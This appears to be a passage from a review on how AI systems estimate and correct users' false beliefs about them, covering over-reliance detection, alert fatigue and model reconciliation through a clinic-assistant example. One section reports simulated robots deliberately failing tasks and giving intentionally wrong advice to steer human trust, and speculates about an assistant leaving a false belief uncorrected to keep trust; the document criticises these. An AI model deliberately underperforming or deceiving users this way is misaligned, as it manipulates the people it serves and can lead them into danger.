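Teachers can easily overestimate what a card shows. To a teacher thinking of colour, a red diamond in bin 1 looks like a clear example of "red goes in bin 1". But one card rules out only 8 of the 24 rules, and to the agent, the rule might just as well be about diamonds.

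#### The nested beliefs

The agent keeps three kinds of probability:

- how likely each sorting rule is, given the cards so far
- how likely the teacher thinks the agent considers each rule, according to each of several models of the teacher
- how likely each of those models is to describe this teacher

After each card, the agent updates its own beliefs about the rule. It also works out how each modelled teacher would expect those beliefs to have changed. The agent assigns a higher probability to a model if it predicted the card that the real teacher chose. The mathematical framework is an interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP), in which the hidden state includes a model of another agent.

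Some of the modelled teachers have one or both of two human biases. The first is the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles what one has in mind. These teachers concentrate on cards that resemble their rule and neglect those that would eliminate the alternatives. In the running example, they keep sorting red and blue cards and assume that the agent has understood the rule.

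The second is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits one's expectations. It affects how teachers interpret the agent's replies. A teacher with a colour rule in mind expects to hear about red and blue and may ignore a remark about diamonds.

The program models both biases with the same mathematics. It changes how probable an observation seems to the teacher according to how similar the observation is to the rule, and a setting controls the effect's strength. The representativeness heuristic distorts what the teacher thinks the agent learns from the cards, while confirmation bias distorts what the teacher learns from the agent's statements.

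#### How a gap triggers a correction

By default, the agent makes a "confidence statement" about something that would be useful to settle, such as "I'm unsure if the Class is Color." It adds an "understanding statement" when its belief about a feature differs enough from what the teacher seems to think it believes. For example, it might say that the teacher seems to want it to know the rule is about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill.

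To decide, the agent calculates a score for each feature:

Score = own probability × sum over teacher models of (probability of the model × supposed probability × gap)

The supposed probability is the one that the modelled teacher attributes to the agent, and the gap is its distance from the agent's own. Suppose the agent gives a 40 per cent chance that the rule is about colour. A biased teacher, whom the agent considers 80 per cent likely, would suppose the figure was 90 per cent. A careful teacher would suppose it was 45 per cent. (These figures are invented.) The score is then:

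0.4 × (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

If the teacher were known to be the careful one, the score would be only 0.009. The agent speaks up when the score passes a limit the researchers chose by trial and error.

#### What happened with 30 teachers

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed the results of 30, leaving out three who misunderstood the task and two whose software failed. Each person taught three versions of the agent. One had the full second-order model. The other two could make only confidence statements, but sometimes made two at once so they gave as much feedback as the first. One of these made double statements whenever the second-order model would have, and the other made them at random times.

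The researchers measured how informative each card was compared with the best card the teacher could have chosen. After double statements, people chose significantly more informative cards for the second-order agent than for either other agent, which suggests the content of the corrections helped. After single statements, both agents that used the second-order model's timing did better than the one with random timing.

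| | Second-order agent | Same timing, no corrections | Random timing, no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of feedback | 3.62 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Confidence in understanding what the agent knew | 2.90 | 2.45 | 2.66 |
| Confidence that the agent knew the rule, when ending | 3.23 | 3.18 | 3.02 |

Only the difference in usefulness was significant. With the second-order agent, people tended to place fewer cards and make fewer premature attempts to end the session, but neither overall difference reached significance. They didn't finish faster or spend less time choosing cards. Many said that the three agents were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart.

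An agent that corrects overestimates of its knowledge should make some people less confident, so the lack of a rise in confidence is not necessarily a failure. A more serious gap is that the study never compared the agent's estimate of the teacher's beliefs with the teacher's actual beliefs. Teaching may have improved because the estimate was accurate, or because any reminder that other rules were still possible would have helped.

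In one simulated session, the agent misread a teacher who had no biases. The teacher was teaching that diamonds go in bin 1, but the agent responded that the teacher seemed to want it to know that squiggles go there. By the end of the session, the agent gave a probability of 0.9 to the correct model of the teacher, so an agent can make a wrong correction before it reaches the right estimate.

### When several beliefs explain the same action

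A patient who writes "my usual tablets" might think that the assistant can see their record, or that it remembers a conversation from last month. If the phrase is equally likely under both beliefs, it doesn't change how probable one is relative to the other, however often the patient uses it. The same problem arose in Brooks and Szafir's program with robots that people avoided for different reasons.

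Which belief the patient holds matters only if the beliefs call for different responses. The reply "I can't see your record or our earlier conversations. Which tablets do you take?" corrects both false beliefs. The patient might also have no false belief and just want to know whether paracetamol is generally safe with other medicines. The first sentence of the reply is then unnecessary, but the question is still useful.

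A belief that isn't on the list is a harder problem, because the program can become almost certain of a wrong explanation. Callaghan and colleagues modelled two biases and acknowledge that people have many more. Adding a "something else" category would help, and so would asking the user a question when none of the listed beliefs predicts what they wrote.

### How quickly the calculation grows

With ten beliefs that a user either holds or doesn't, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. With 20, there are more than a million. If the system also considers eight kinds of user with different biases, there are eight times as many combinations, and it has to update its estimate for each one after every message.

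Callaghan and colleagues kept this manageable by using a small game and by tracking beliefs without calculating the best long-term plan, which is the part of an I-POMDP that takes the most computation. They say the approach needs further work before it can handle more complex tasks. Brooks and Szafir assumed that a person's belief about the robot stayed the same throughout each encounter, which wouldn't suit a conversation meant partly to correct that belief.

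A health assistant can avoid most of the work of estimating users' beliefs by tracking only those that could make its advice unsafe, such as whether users think it has their record or remembers earlier conversations. It probably doesn't need to model what users think it thinks about their beliefs. Brooks and Szafir cite research on competitive games in which reasoning beyond the second order brought diminishing returns.

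### Using the estimate to manipulate people

A system that can estimate what people believe about it can also plan to change those beliefs, and not necessarily to make them more accurate. In simulations, Chen and colleagues gave their robot a 90 per cent chance of dropping the wine glass and allowed it to fail on purpose. The robot first reached for the can to see whether the person would step in. If they didn't, it inferred that they trusted it too much and deliberately failed with the bottles. It then went for the glass, when the person was likely to stop it.

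This worked slightly better than trying to maximise trust, with an average score of −1.36 instead of −1.65. The person was right to guard the glass, but falsely believed that the robot couldn't handle bottles. Chen and colleagues point out that their robot arm couldn't speak. That limitation doesn't justify a chatbot leaving users with a false belief, because it can tell them what it is bad at.

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a more direct kind of manipulation, also in simulation. Their robot advised a person on whether to wear protective gear before entering a building. When the robot's model was based on the assumption that a distrustful person would do the opposite of its advice, the robot sometimes recommended what it calculated to be the wrong choice so that the person would make the right one. If that assumption were mistaken,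 the person would follow the robot's advice into danger.

The researchers largely corrected this by adding a reward for gaining trust, which mattered most early in the mission, and the team's performance suffered little. But such a reward could cause other problems in a commercial product. An assistant might not correct a patient's mistaken belief about the medical record, because people who think the assistant knows their history are likely to trust it more.

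The clinic can guard against this by restricting what the estimate may influence. The assistant could use it to decide when to explain what it can't see or to ask for a missing fact, but not to choose which medicine or paid service to recommend. The developers could test the restriction by asking the assistant each question twice, changing only the estimate of what the user believes, and checking that the medical advice stays the same.

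## Detecting a mismatch and alerting the user

Knowing that a user probably holds a false belief helps only if somebody corrects it before the user acts on it. Developers can find some mismatches before release by comparing how a system works with how people are likely to think it works. Others appear only once people use the system, which must then detect them from what people do or write and decide whether to interrupt.

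### Searching a design for mode confusion

A mode is a state of a system that determines what a user's action does. With caps lock on, for example, the same key types a different character. Mode confusion occurs when a system is in a different mode from the one its user assumes. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) shows how a computer can search a design for mode confusion. The paper's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators.

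A captain had permission to climb to 5,000 feet and turned on "altitude capture", a setting that makes the autopilot stop climbing at a chosen altitude. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode and turned off altitude capture, which the new mode made unnecessary. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode and left nothing to stop the climb. The only sign of the problem was a small window that had changed from "ALT" to blank. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

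Rushby described the autopilot as a state machine, which is a list of possible states and the events that move the system between them. A second, simpler state machine stood for the pilot's mental model. In it, altitude capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot turns it off. The two machines agree if the pilot expects the climb to stop exactly when the autopilot is set to stop it, either because capture is on or because it is already levelling off. A program then tried the events in every possible order, looking for a sequence that broke this rule. It found one in 0.24 seconds:

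| Event | Autopilot mode | Altitude capture | Pilot expects the climb to stop | Autopilot will stop the climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing | Off | No | No |
| Pilot turns capture on | Climbing | On | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot changes the rate of climb | Climbing | Off | Yes | **No** |

The search also helped check repairs. Two other researchers had studied the incident by hand and proposed a change to the autopilot. When Rushby added their change, the program found a new mismatch, in which telling the autopilot to hold its current altitude turned capture off without the pilot expecting it. Fixing that exposed a third mismatch, where a second press of the capture button no longer cancelled the levelling off. After one more change, the program found no mismatch in any of the seven states the design could reach.

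Rushby then modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that reversed the pilot's belief at random. A light that showed whether capture was on prevented any surprises, as long as the pilot looked at it before each action.

The method covers every sequence of events, whereas test pilots can try only a few. But it finds mismatches only with the mental models that developers think to write down. Rushby did not measure any real pilot's beliefs and did not know whether the simplified model matched the real autopilot. Byrnes and Sturton (2019) later applied model checking to cars in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, and found 52 state transitions that broke at least one of their rules for keeping drivers informed.

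The app around a language model may have only a few states, even though nobody can list every state of the model itself. Suppose the clinic's app keeps the patient's age for the current conversation and starts a new conversation after 30 minutes without a message. The parent types that the patient is six, gets a dosage and puts the phone down. Four hours later, the parent asks how much to give next, thinking the assistant still has the age, but the app has cleared it. As with the autopilot, the system changed state without any action by the user. A search of the design would find this sequence, and the developers could fix it by making the app tell the user that it has started a new conversation and no longer has the patient's age.

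### CRiDiT, a running measure of misplaced trust

Checks before release can't cover what each user comes to believe during a conversation. CRiDiT, the chatbot that Ding and colleagues described in September 2026, tries to detect misplaced trust as it happens. Besides estimating the user's trust from their choices and ratings, it estimates how trustworthy the chatbot is. Both estimates run from 0 to 1, and the program subtracts one from the other:

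Gap = estimated user trust − estimated system trustworthiness

A gap above a set threshold counts as over-trust, and one equally far below zero counts as under-trust. The researchers set the lowest threshold, 0.06, for legal questions, which they considered riskiest. The threshold was 0.07 for financial questions and 0.08 for hiring. Users who over-trusted the system saw a message telling them to verify the output carefully because the system can make mistakes, while those who under-trusted it saw one saying that it generally performs well and that they could rely on it.

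Fifteen people used the chatbot, five for each subject, in sessions that produced 144 recorded steps. Without telling them, a researcher added faults to some answers and had the chatbot correct or explain others. Ding and colleagues published the full record of one session, by a participant with no legal background:

| Step | What happened | User trust | System trustworthiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
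| 1 | The session began | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | The researcher added a fault | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | The user's trust rose | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | The researcher added a second fault | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | The user's trust fell | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
| 8 | The chatbot corrected its answer | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |
| 9 | The user noticed an inconsistency in the correction | 0.650 | 0.730 | −0.080 |
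| 10 | The user's trust rose after an explanation | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 |

At step 3, the gap shrank because the chatbot got worse and the user didn't react. The program had initially classed the user as too distrustful, so the fault made the user's trust look better calibrated. A small gap can therefore appear by accident, even when the user doesn't understand the system.

#### How people responded to faults and warnings

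Across all sessions, the estimate of user trust did not change after 16 of the 25 faults. People may have missed these faults or noticed them and not minded. Either way, users can't be relied on to lower their trust when a system's answers get worse.

The warnings had little visible effect. User trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps (81 per cent) when the program detected over-trust and displayed only the standard warning, and on 19 of 29 steps (66 per cent) when it detected no mismatch and so displayed no warning. The two groups of steps differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that the warning made people reconsider.

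Correcting the answer narrowed the gap on all six over-trust steps where the researcher tried it, compared with one of four where the chatbot only added an explanation. However, the program automatically raises its estimate of the system's trustworthiness when a researcher records a correction. The gap narrowed because this estimate rose, even though user trust also rose on three of the six steps. A corrected answer is good for the user, but these results don't show that anyone became more careful.

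#### Why the gap is unreliable

The program took its initial estimate of the language model's trustworthiness, 0.925, from the model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. The participants' initial trust ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so all 15 began in "under-trust" before they had asked anything. In the fever case, such a program might tell a cautious parent to rely on the assistant because its model scored highly on a general test, even though the assistant had no information that the patient was a child.

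After that, the trustworthiness estimate depended on the researcher, who chose each fault and entered a number for its severity, so the experiment didn't test whether a program can detect its own mistakes. If a user sensibly lost trust in the chatbot because of a mistake the researcher hadn't recorded, the program could classify that user as too distrustful.

The two estimates also changed at different times. The program lowered the system's score before the user saw a faulty answer, but updated the user's trust only after they had rated it. The gap of +0.384 at step 5 compares the system's score after the second fault with the user's trust before they saw that fault. Once the user had responded, the gap fell to +0.158. In a less extreme case, the delay alone could produce a mismatch that disappears a step later. A designer could avoid this by calculating the gap only after the user responds.

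Correcting for the delay makes the rise in trust at step 4 look worse, because it was the user's response to the chatbot's first faulty answer.

Finally, the thresholds were too sensitive to be useful. The program found a mismatch on 103 of the 144 steps, and even with a threshold of 0.15, about half of the steps would have counted as mismatches. The legal group had the strictest threshold but the lowest mismatch rate, at 64 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the financial group. This was because the gaps in legal sessions were smaller. Ding and colleagues conclude that a system should keep the evidence behind each estimate instead of reducing everything to two numbers. An output such as "the parent thinks I have the record" would be much more useful to the clinic than a gap of 0.15.

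### Detecting over-reliance from choices

A system can also look for over-reliance without quantifying trust. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, compared people's choices with the choices that would have worked best. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and decided at each checkpoint whether to let it look for potholes automatically or to inspect a photograph themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather but only 50 per cent in a storm. The researchers expected people inspecting photographs to be right at least 75 per cent of the time in any weather.

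Choosing the automatic inspection during the storm therefore counted as over-trust. If someone did this at a checkpoint and had also done it at one or both of the previous two, the program displayed or played a cue. Everyone could also see a constant indicator of the drone's current reliability. The table shows how often people in each group chose to inspect the road themselves:

| Cue | Good weather | Storm |
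|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% |

Without a cue, people did not significantly change their behaviour in the storm, although the indicator showed that the drone had become unreliable. The written cue worked best. People who saw it were also significantly better at telling damaged from undamaged road than people without a cue. Their overall accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without a cue, but the differences in accuracy between the five groups were not significant. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the written cue worked because it was the only one to mention the user's choice. The results cover 116 of the 194 participants, because the others steered the drone off course and ran out of time.

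This method requires the system to know when it is less reliable than the user. The researchers knew this because they controlled the weather. The fever case is similar in that the parent knows the patient's age and the assistant can only guess it. If a user is about to follow a dose without having given an age, the assistant could treat this as a sign of over-reliance. But it estimates that 80 per cent of the users it flagged would be asking about an adult, for whom the adult dose would be suitable.

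A cue can also change people's minds when it shouldn't. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) reports early results from an online game in which players decided each round whether to use a robot's findings. When a robot that had been earning points said it would do badly in the next round, the number of players using its findings fell from 23 to 13. When a robot that had lost points in every round apologised and promised to do better, the number rose from 10 to 18. After about two rounds, players ignored both kinds of message. A system that gives false alarms can therefore do harm at first and then lose its influence.

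More recent methods try to predict a cue's effect before showing it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) describes one of them, Pred-RC, which estimates how likely a person is to rely on the system with and without the cue.

### Signs of over-reliance in how people work

People who accept wrong answers may also work differently from people who catch them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people as they used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had given the chatbot false information to include, and measured over-reliance mainly by how much of it appeared in participants' work.

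A program grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and the researchers looked for groups with unusually high or low over-reliance. They found five patterns:

- **Copying:** in trip planning, people who relied too much typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who relied less did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
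- **Reading the task first:** some people began by scrolling through the task for a while before using the chatbot. In trip planning, this pattern appeared only with low over-reliance.
- **Going back for each item:** in the ranking task, people who relied too much returned to the chatbot before each choice. Others read its answer once and then finished the ranking themselves.
- **Broad or detailed editing:** when summarising, people who relied too much scrolled through the page and pasted long passages, while others changed particular words.
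- **Hesitating and then accepting:** some people paused for a long time and questioned the chatbot, but accepted its false answer anyway.

The last pattern came from only nine people or stretches of activity in one task, but it matters for detection because a follow-up question might look like evidence that the user is checking the answer. But in this study, the researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors, so asking it again gave people more reasons to believe something false.

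Liu and colleagues found correlations and did not test a live alert. The signs also varied between tasks, and the participants were mostly young people from two universities, working on computers. Someone who copies a correct answer quickly may just be efficient. A parent reading a dose on a phone may not copy or type anything, so the clinic would have little data beyond the time the parent spent on the page.

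### Noticing that a request rests on a false belief

Sometimes the request itself reveals the mistake. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who gets a missing-package error and asks an AI agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different software environment, so an agent that only does what the programmer asks won't fix the error.

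BASIS is a set of 390 such cases about programming, education, culture and personal preferences. In one, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. One model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to help it mix, while GPT-5 explained that the paste shouldn't go into the pot.

The researchers compared several ways of asking for a solution. The average scores for GPT-5.6 Sol were:

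| What the model had to do | Solution score |
|---|---|
| Help the user | 24.4 |
| Reason step by step, then help | 26.0 |
| Work out what the user believes, then help | 37.5 |
| The same, after seeing ten turns of conversation | 68.4 |

Telling the model to consider the user's beliefs helped, as did more evidence about the user, but general reasoning hardly helped. The clinic could therefore try adding an instruction such as "Before answering, consider what this person may wrongly assume you know". The scores come mainly from Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that was also one of the six tested. On a sample of 300 answers, its ratings of solutions matched those of human experts 83 per cent of the time.

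Ruan and colleagues also examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents. About 47 per cent of the programmers' instructions were incomplete or wrong for what they were trying to do. The agents recognised the problem and adapted their actions in only 19.1 per cent of these cases. That figure probably understates how often they noticed, because it leaves out cases where they only asked for clarification. In the fever case, asking for the age would be the right response.

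Every case in BASIS contains a false belief, so the scores don't measure how often a model would "correct" a user who was right. A model that challenged every request might score well but be unbearable to use.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

False alarms matter because dangerous mismatches may be rare. Suppose that 2 per cent of questions to the clinic's assistant rest on a false belief that would make the advice unsafe. A detector catches 90 per cent of these (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent for 95 per cent of the other questions (its specificity). All these figures are invented. In 10,000 questions:

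- 200 rest on a dangerous false belief, and the detector catches 180 of them.
- 9,800 do not, and the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, or 490.

Share of alerts that are right = 180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

Nearly three in four alerts are false, although the detector sounds accurate. Even if it caught every mismatch, only 29 per cent of its alerts would be correct, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of harmless questions. To make half the alerts correct, the developers would need to raise specificity from 95 to about 98.2 per cent.

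This may still seem a good bargain. On the scale used earlier, an overdose costs 100 and a question costs 2. If each correct alert prevented an overdose, an average alert would save 27 and cost 2. But this assumes that people act on the alerts, and they may stop doing so if most are false. A stricter detector could then prevent more harm even though it misses more mismatches:

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
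|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99.5% |
| Correct alerts per 10,000 questions | 180 | 120 |
| False alerts per 10,000 questions | 490 | 49 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 27% | 71% |
| Share of correct alerts that users act on | 20% | 90% |
| Dangerous mismatches corrected | 36 | 108 |

The result depends on how users respond, and the last percentages are assumptions. Users would have to act on 60 per cent of the sensitive detector's correct alerts for it to correct as many mismatches as the strict one.

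### What happened with medication alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software has long warned clinicians about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and other risks, and clinicians can usually override the warnings. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined the results of earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 per cent of drug interaction alerts. The rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

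People often attribute such figures to alert fatigue, in which too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, lead people to dismiss them all. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that false alerts can make clinicians override alerts out of habit and miss those that could prevent harm. Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more alerts and reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The study can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

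#### A high override rate can reflect good judgement

Overriding a false alert is the right thing to do. If users saw the sensitive detector's 670 alerts and overrode 80 per cent of them, the 536 overrides would at best include all 490 false alerts and 46 correct ones. At worst, they would include all 180 correct alerts, and the alerts would protect nobody even though the override rate was the same.

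O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar range in the hospital studies, where the share of inappropriate overrides ran from 3.2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Only five of the 44 studies they reviewed looked at what happened to patients.

Clinicians' stated reasons can help explain why they override an alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 59.6 per cent of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In nearly nine out of ten overrides, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or discuss it with the patient. Some may have picked a reason just to close the alert, but others probably had a sensible plan.

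Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews explained how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. They point to a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. If clinicians had been dismissing alerts out of fatigue, the rates should have been similar across alert types. The clinicians may instead have underestimated how serious the interactions were, in which case clearer wording would help more than fewer alerts.

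#### Alerts that people act on

Despite the overrides, medication alerts seem to help. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient-safety research, found moderately strong evidence linking them to fewer medication errors. The evidence that they prevent harm to patients was weaker overall, but moderately strong for improved or targeted alerts.

The best evidence for showing fewer alerts comes from a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, where the software warned only about high-risk drug combinations. According to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, patients received 12 per cent fewer of those combinations.

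Alerts based on facts about the individual patient may also get more attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37 per cent of these warnings, and the rate hardly changed between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60 per cent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and, judging from the paper's figures, about 4 per cent when the patient had not. Clinicians may have reasoned that a drug the patient had already taken was safe. An alert that explained why past use didn't rule out the risk might have persuaded more of them.

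The timing of an alert also matters. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to check which medicines a patient takes at home. Doctors saw it too early to respond usefully, because pharmacists had not yet done their part of the check. Another alert, about patients at risk of suicide, gave nurses no way to act on it from within the alert.

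### When to interrupt and what to say

The clinic's assistant should interrupt only when a mismatch could cause serious harm, the user is about to act on it and the user can do something about it. Less serious mismatches can go in the ordinary reply, and many need no response:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| A parent asks for a dose without giving an age | Ask for the age before giving any dose |
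| A user asks about common side effects and seems to think the assistant has their record | Answer, and add one line saying that it doesn't |
| A user thinks the assistant remembers last month's conversation and asks when the clinic opens | Give the opening hours |

In the first case, the assistant can check whether the age is missing, which is much more reliable than guessing what the parent thinks, so the developers don't need a detector of false beliefs. They should use inference about users' beliefs only when no missing detail reveals the mismatch, for example when a user has listed two medicines but assumes that the assistant can see a third in their record.

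The system should tell the user which belief is false, explain why it matters now and ask for one specific thing. CRiDiT's advice to verify the output could appear beside any answer, so it gives the user no reason to treat this answer differently. The parent whose conversation had expired could see: "This is a new conversation, so I no longer have your child's age. The dose depends on it. How old is your child?" This message also doesn't accuse the parent of trusting the assistant too much, an accusation the system can't verify and the parent may resent.

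After launch, the clinic should track how people respond to correct alerts, since it can't detect fatigue from the override rate alone. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses below an established baseline. Suppose that 70 of 100 users supply the missing fact after a correct alert in the first month, but only 50 of 100 do so six months later. A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If it continues and affects every type of alert, the assistant is probably interrupting too often. If it affects only one type, the developers should first check that alert's content and timing.

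## Correcting the user's mental model and reducing over-reliance

An alert helps only if it changes what the user does next, and CRiDiT's standard warning had little visible effect. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier research to name three influences on whether people rely on an AI: how likely they think it is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A parent might accept an adult dose for a child because they think the assistant has read the child's medical record, because its answers have always been right before, or because they are too tired to check. Telling the parent that the assistant doesn't have the record would help if they thought it did, but not if they already knew and were skimming.

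### Supplying the missing fact

Researchers in AI planning, who write programs that work out sequences of actions for robots and other machines, have a method for choosing what to tell a user. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, objected that most programs explained a plan using only their own picture of the task. If the user's picture is different, such an explanation is a "soliloquy". They proposed model reconciliation, which has three steps:

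1. The system takes the plan that is best according to its own model of the situation, the goal and the possible actions.
2. It checks whether the plan is also the best one in the user's model. If so, it has nothing to explain.
3. If not, it searches for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that would make the plan the best one.

If π* is the system's plan, M is the user's model and E is the set of corrections, the system looks for the smallest E for which:

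Cost of π* in (M + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (M + E)

Their example was a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down, so tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step. They lack three facts, but they only need to know that the robot can't move until its arm is tucked in.

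The same calculation works for the fever question. In the parent's model, the assistant already knows that the patient is six and could give the child's dose with no loss, so asking for the age, which has a loss of 2 on the invented scale, looks pointless. The assistant then explains, "I can't see your medical record." In the corrected model, the assistant would have to guess the age if it didn't ask. The expected loss is 20 if it assumes an adult and 4 if it assumes a child. Asking still has a loss of 2, so the question now makes sense.

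"I don't know the patient's age" would also justify the question, and it is just as short. But the parent might conclude that the record lacks a date of birth, and then leave out an allergy. The method treats all corrections as equally important unless the designer weights them differently, as Chakraborti and colleagues allow. The clinic should favour the fact that also explains later questions.

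#### When one fact is not enough

The smallest explanation can stop working once the user learns more. Suppose the person watching Fetch then learns that it must lower its torso before moving, but not that tucking in the arm lowers the torso. The plan now seems to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer explanation that stays valid whatever else the user learns about the system's model.

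The bigger difficulty is that the 2017 method assumes the system knows the user's model. A parent who thinks the assistant remembers last month's conversation will still find the question odd after hearing about the record. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a 2018 extension that looks for one explanation that suits several possible user models. In the clinic case, a reply does the same if it rules out both the record and earlier conversations as sources of the assistant's information.

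A small follow-up, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested the idea by having 27 people judge a search-and-rescue robot's routes using a map that might be out of date. They could give up a few points to see corrections to the map. Those who did were overwhelmingly able to tell whether a route was the best one. However, the results cover only people who had asked for corrections, so they don't show how many would have judged correctly without them.

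The robot could also avoid explaining by taking the route the person expected. These routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes, which needed 2.5 corrections on average. Similarly, the assistant could answer at once, as the parent expects, but its expected loss would be at least 4 instead of 2.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that does without a formal model of the user. It gives a language model access to the records kept by a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. When a user asks why the arm can't pick up a "greenish cup", the system checks in turn whether the robot's records cover such objects, whether the robot can already do what the user wants, whether it has located this cup, and whether something is blocking the action. The system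 reports the first mismatch it finds.

The clinic's assistant would need to make similar distinctions. "I can't see medical records" and "I can see records, but I found none for this child" should lead a parent to expect different things next time.

Besch and colleagues also let the user correct the robot, because the mistake may be the robot's. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed. In tests on 40 invented exchanges, each run three times, the program correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79 per cent of blocked actions. Many of the errors came from obscure names in the robot's records, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, and adding a glossary raised the score for blocked actions to 92 per cent. The researchers have not yet tested whether the explanations change what users believe.

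### Teaching people what each side does well

Capability guidance teaches people what they and the system are each good at. It is meant to improve general impressions, such as "this assistant is good at medicine, so it will get my question right," which a single fact won't correct.

*The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that compared AI recommendations with and without a display of the AI's uncertainty. The display improved neither the joint performance of person and AI nor people's mental models of the AI. Adding guidance on human and AI capabilities significantly improved correct self-reliance, meaning that people were better at trusting their own judgement when it was right, but it improved overall team performance only "to some extent".

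A likely reason is that an uncertainty display shows people that the AI may be wrong, but not whether they would do any better. A parent who sees "80 per cent" still has to decide whether to rely on the AI's judgement or their own. The clinic could have the AI explain that it has the standard doses, but that the parent knows who is ill, what that person weighs and what they have already taken.

The guidance was added to the uncertainty displays, so the result supports the combination more than guidance alone. Exploratory analyses suggested that the difficulty and type of case could affect performance, whereas skill with numbers and enjoyment of hard thinking did not seem to. If that holds, the clinic should write its guidance around the kinds of questions parents get wrong, rather than produce separate versions for people who are good and bad with numbers.

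### Showing people how the system fails

Developers can also demonstrate a system's weakness before people start using it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 418 people in the UK, who rated an AI's assessments of 15 images of skin marks. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the AI.

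The researchers varied the introduction. One group saw no examples, and others saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's prediction a lot, even though the skin mark was the same.

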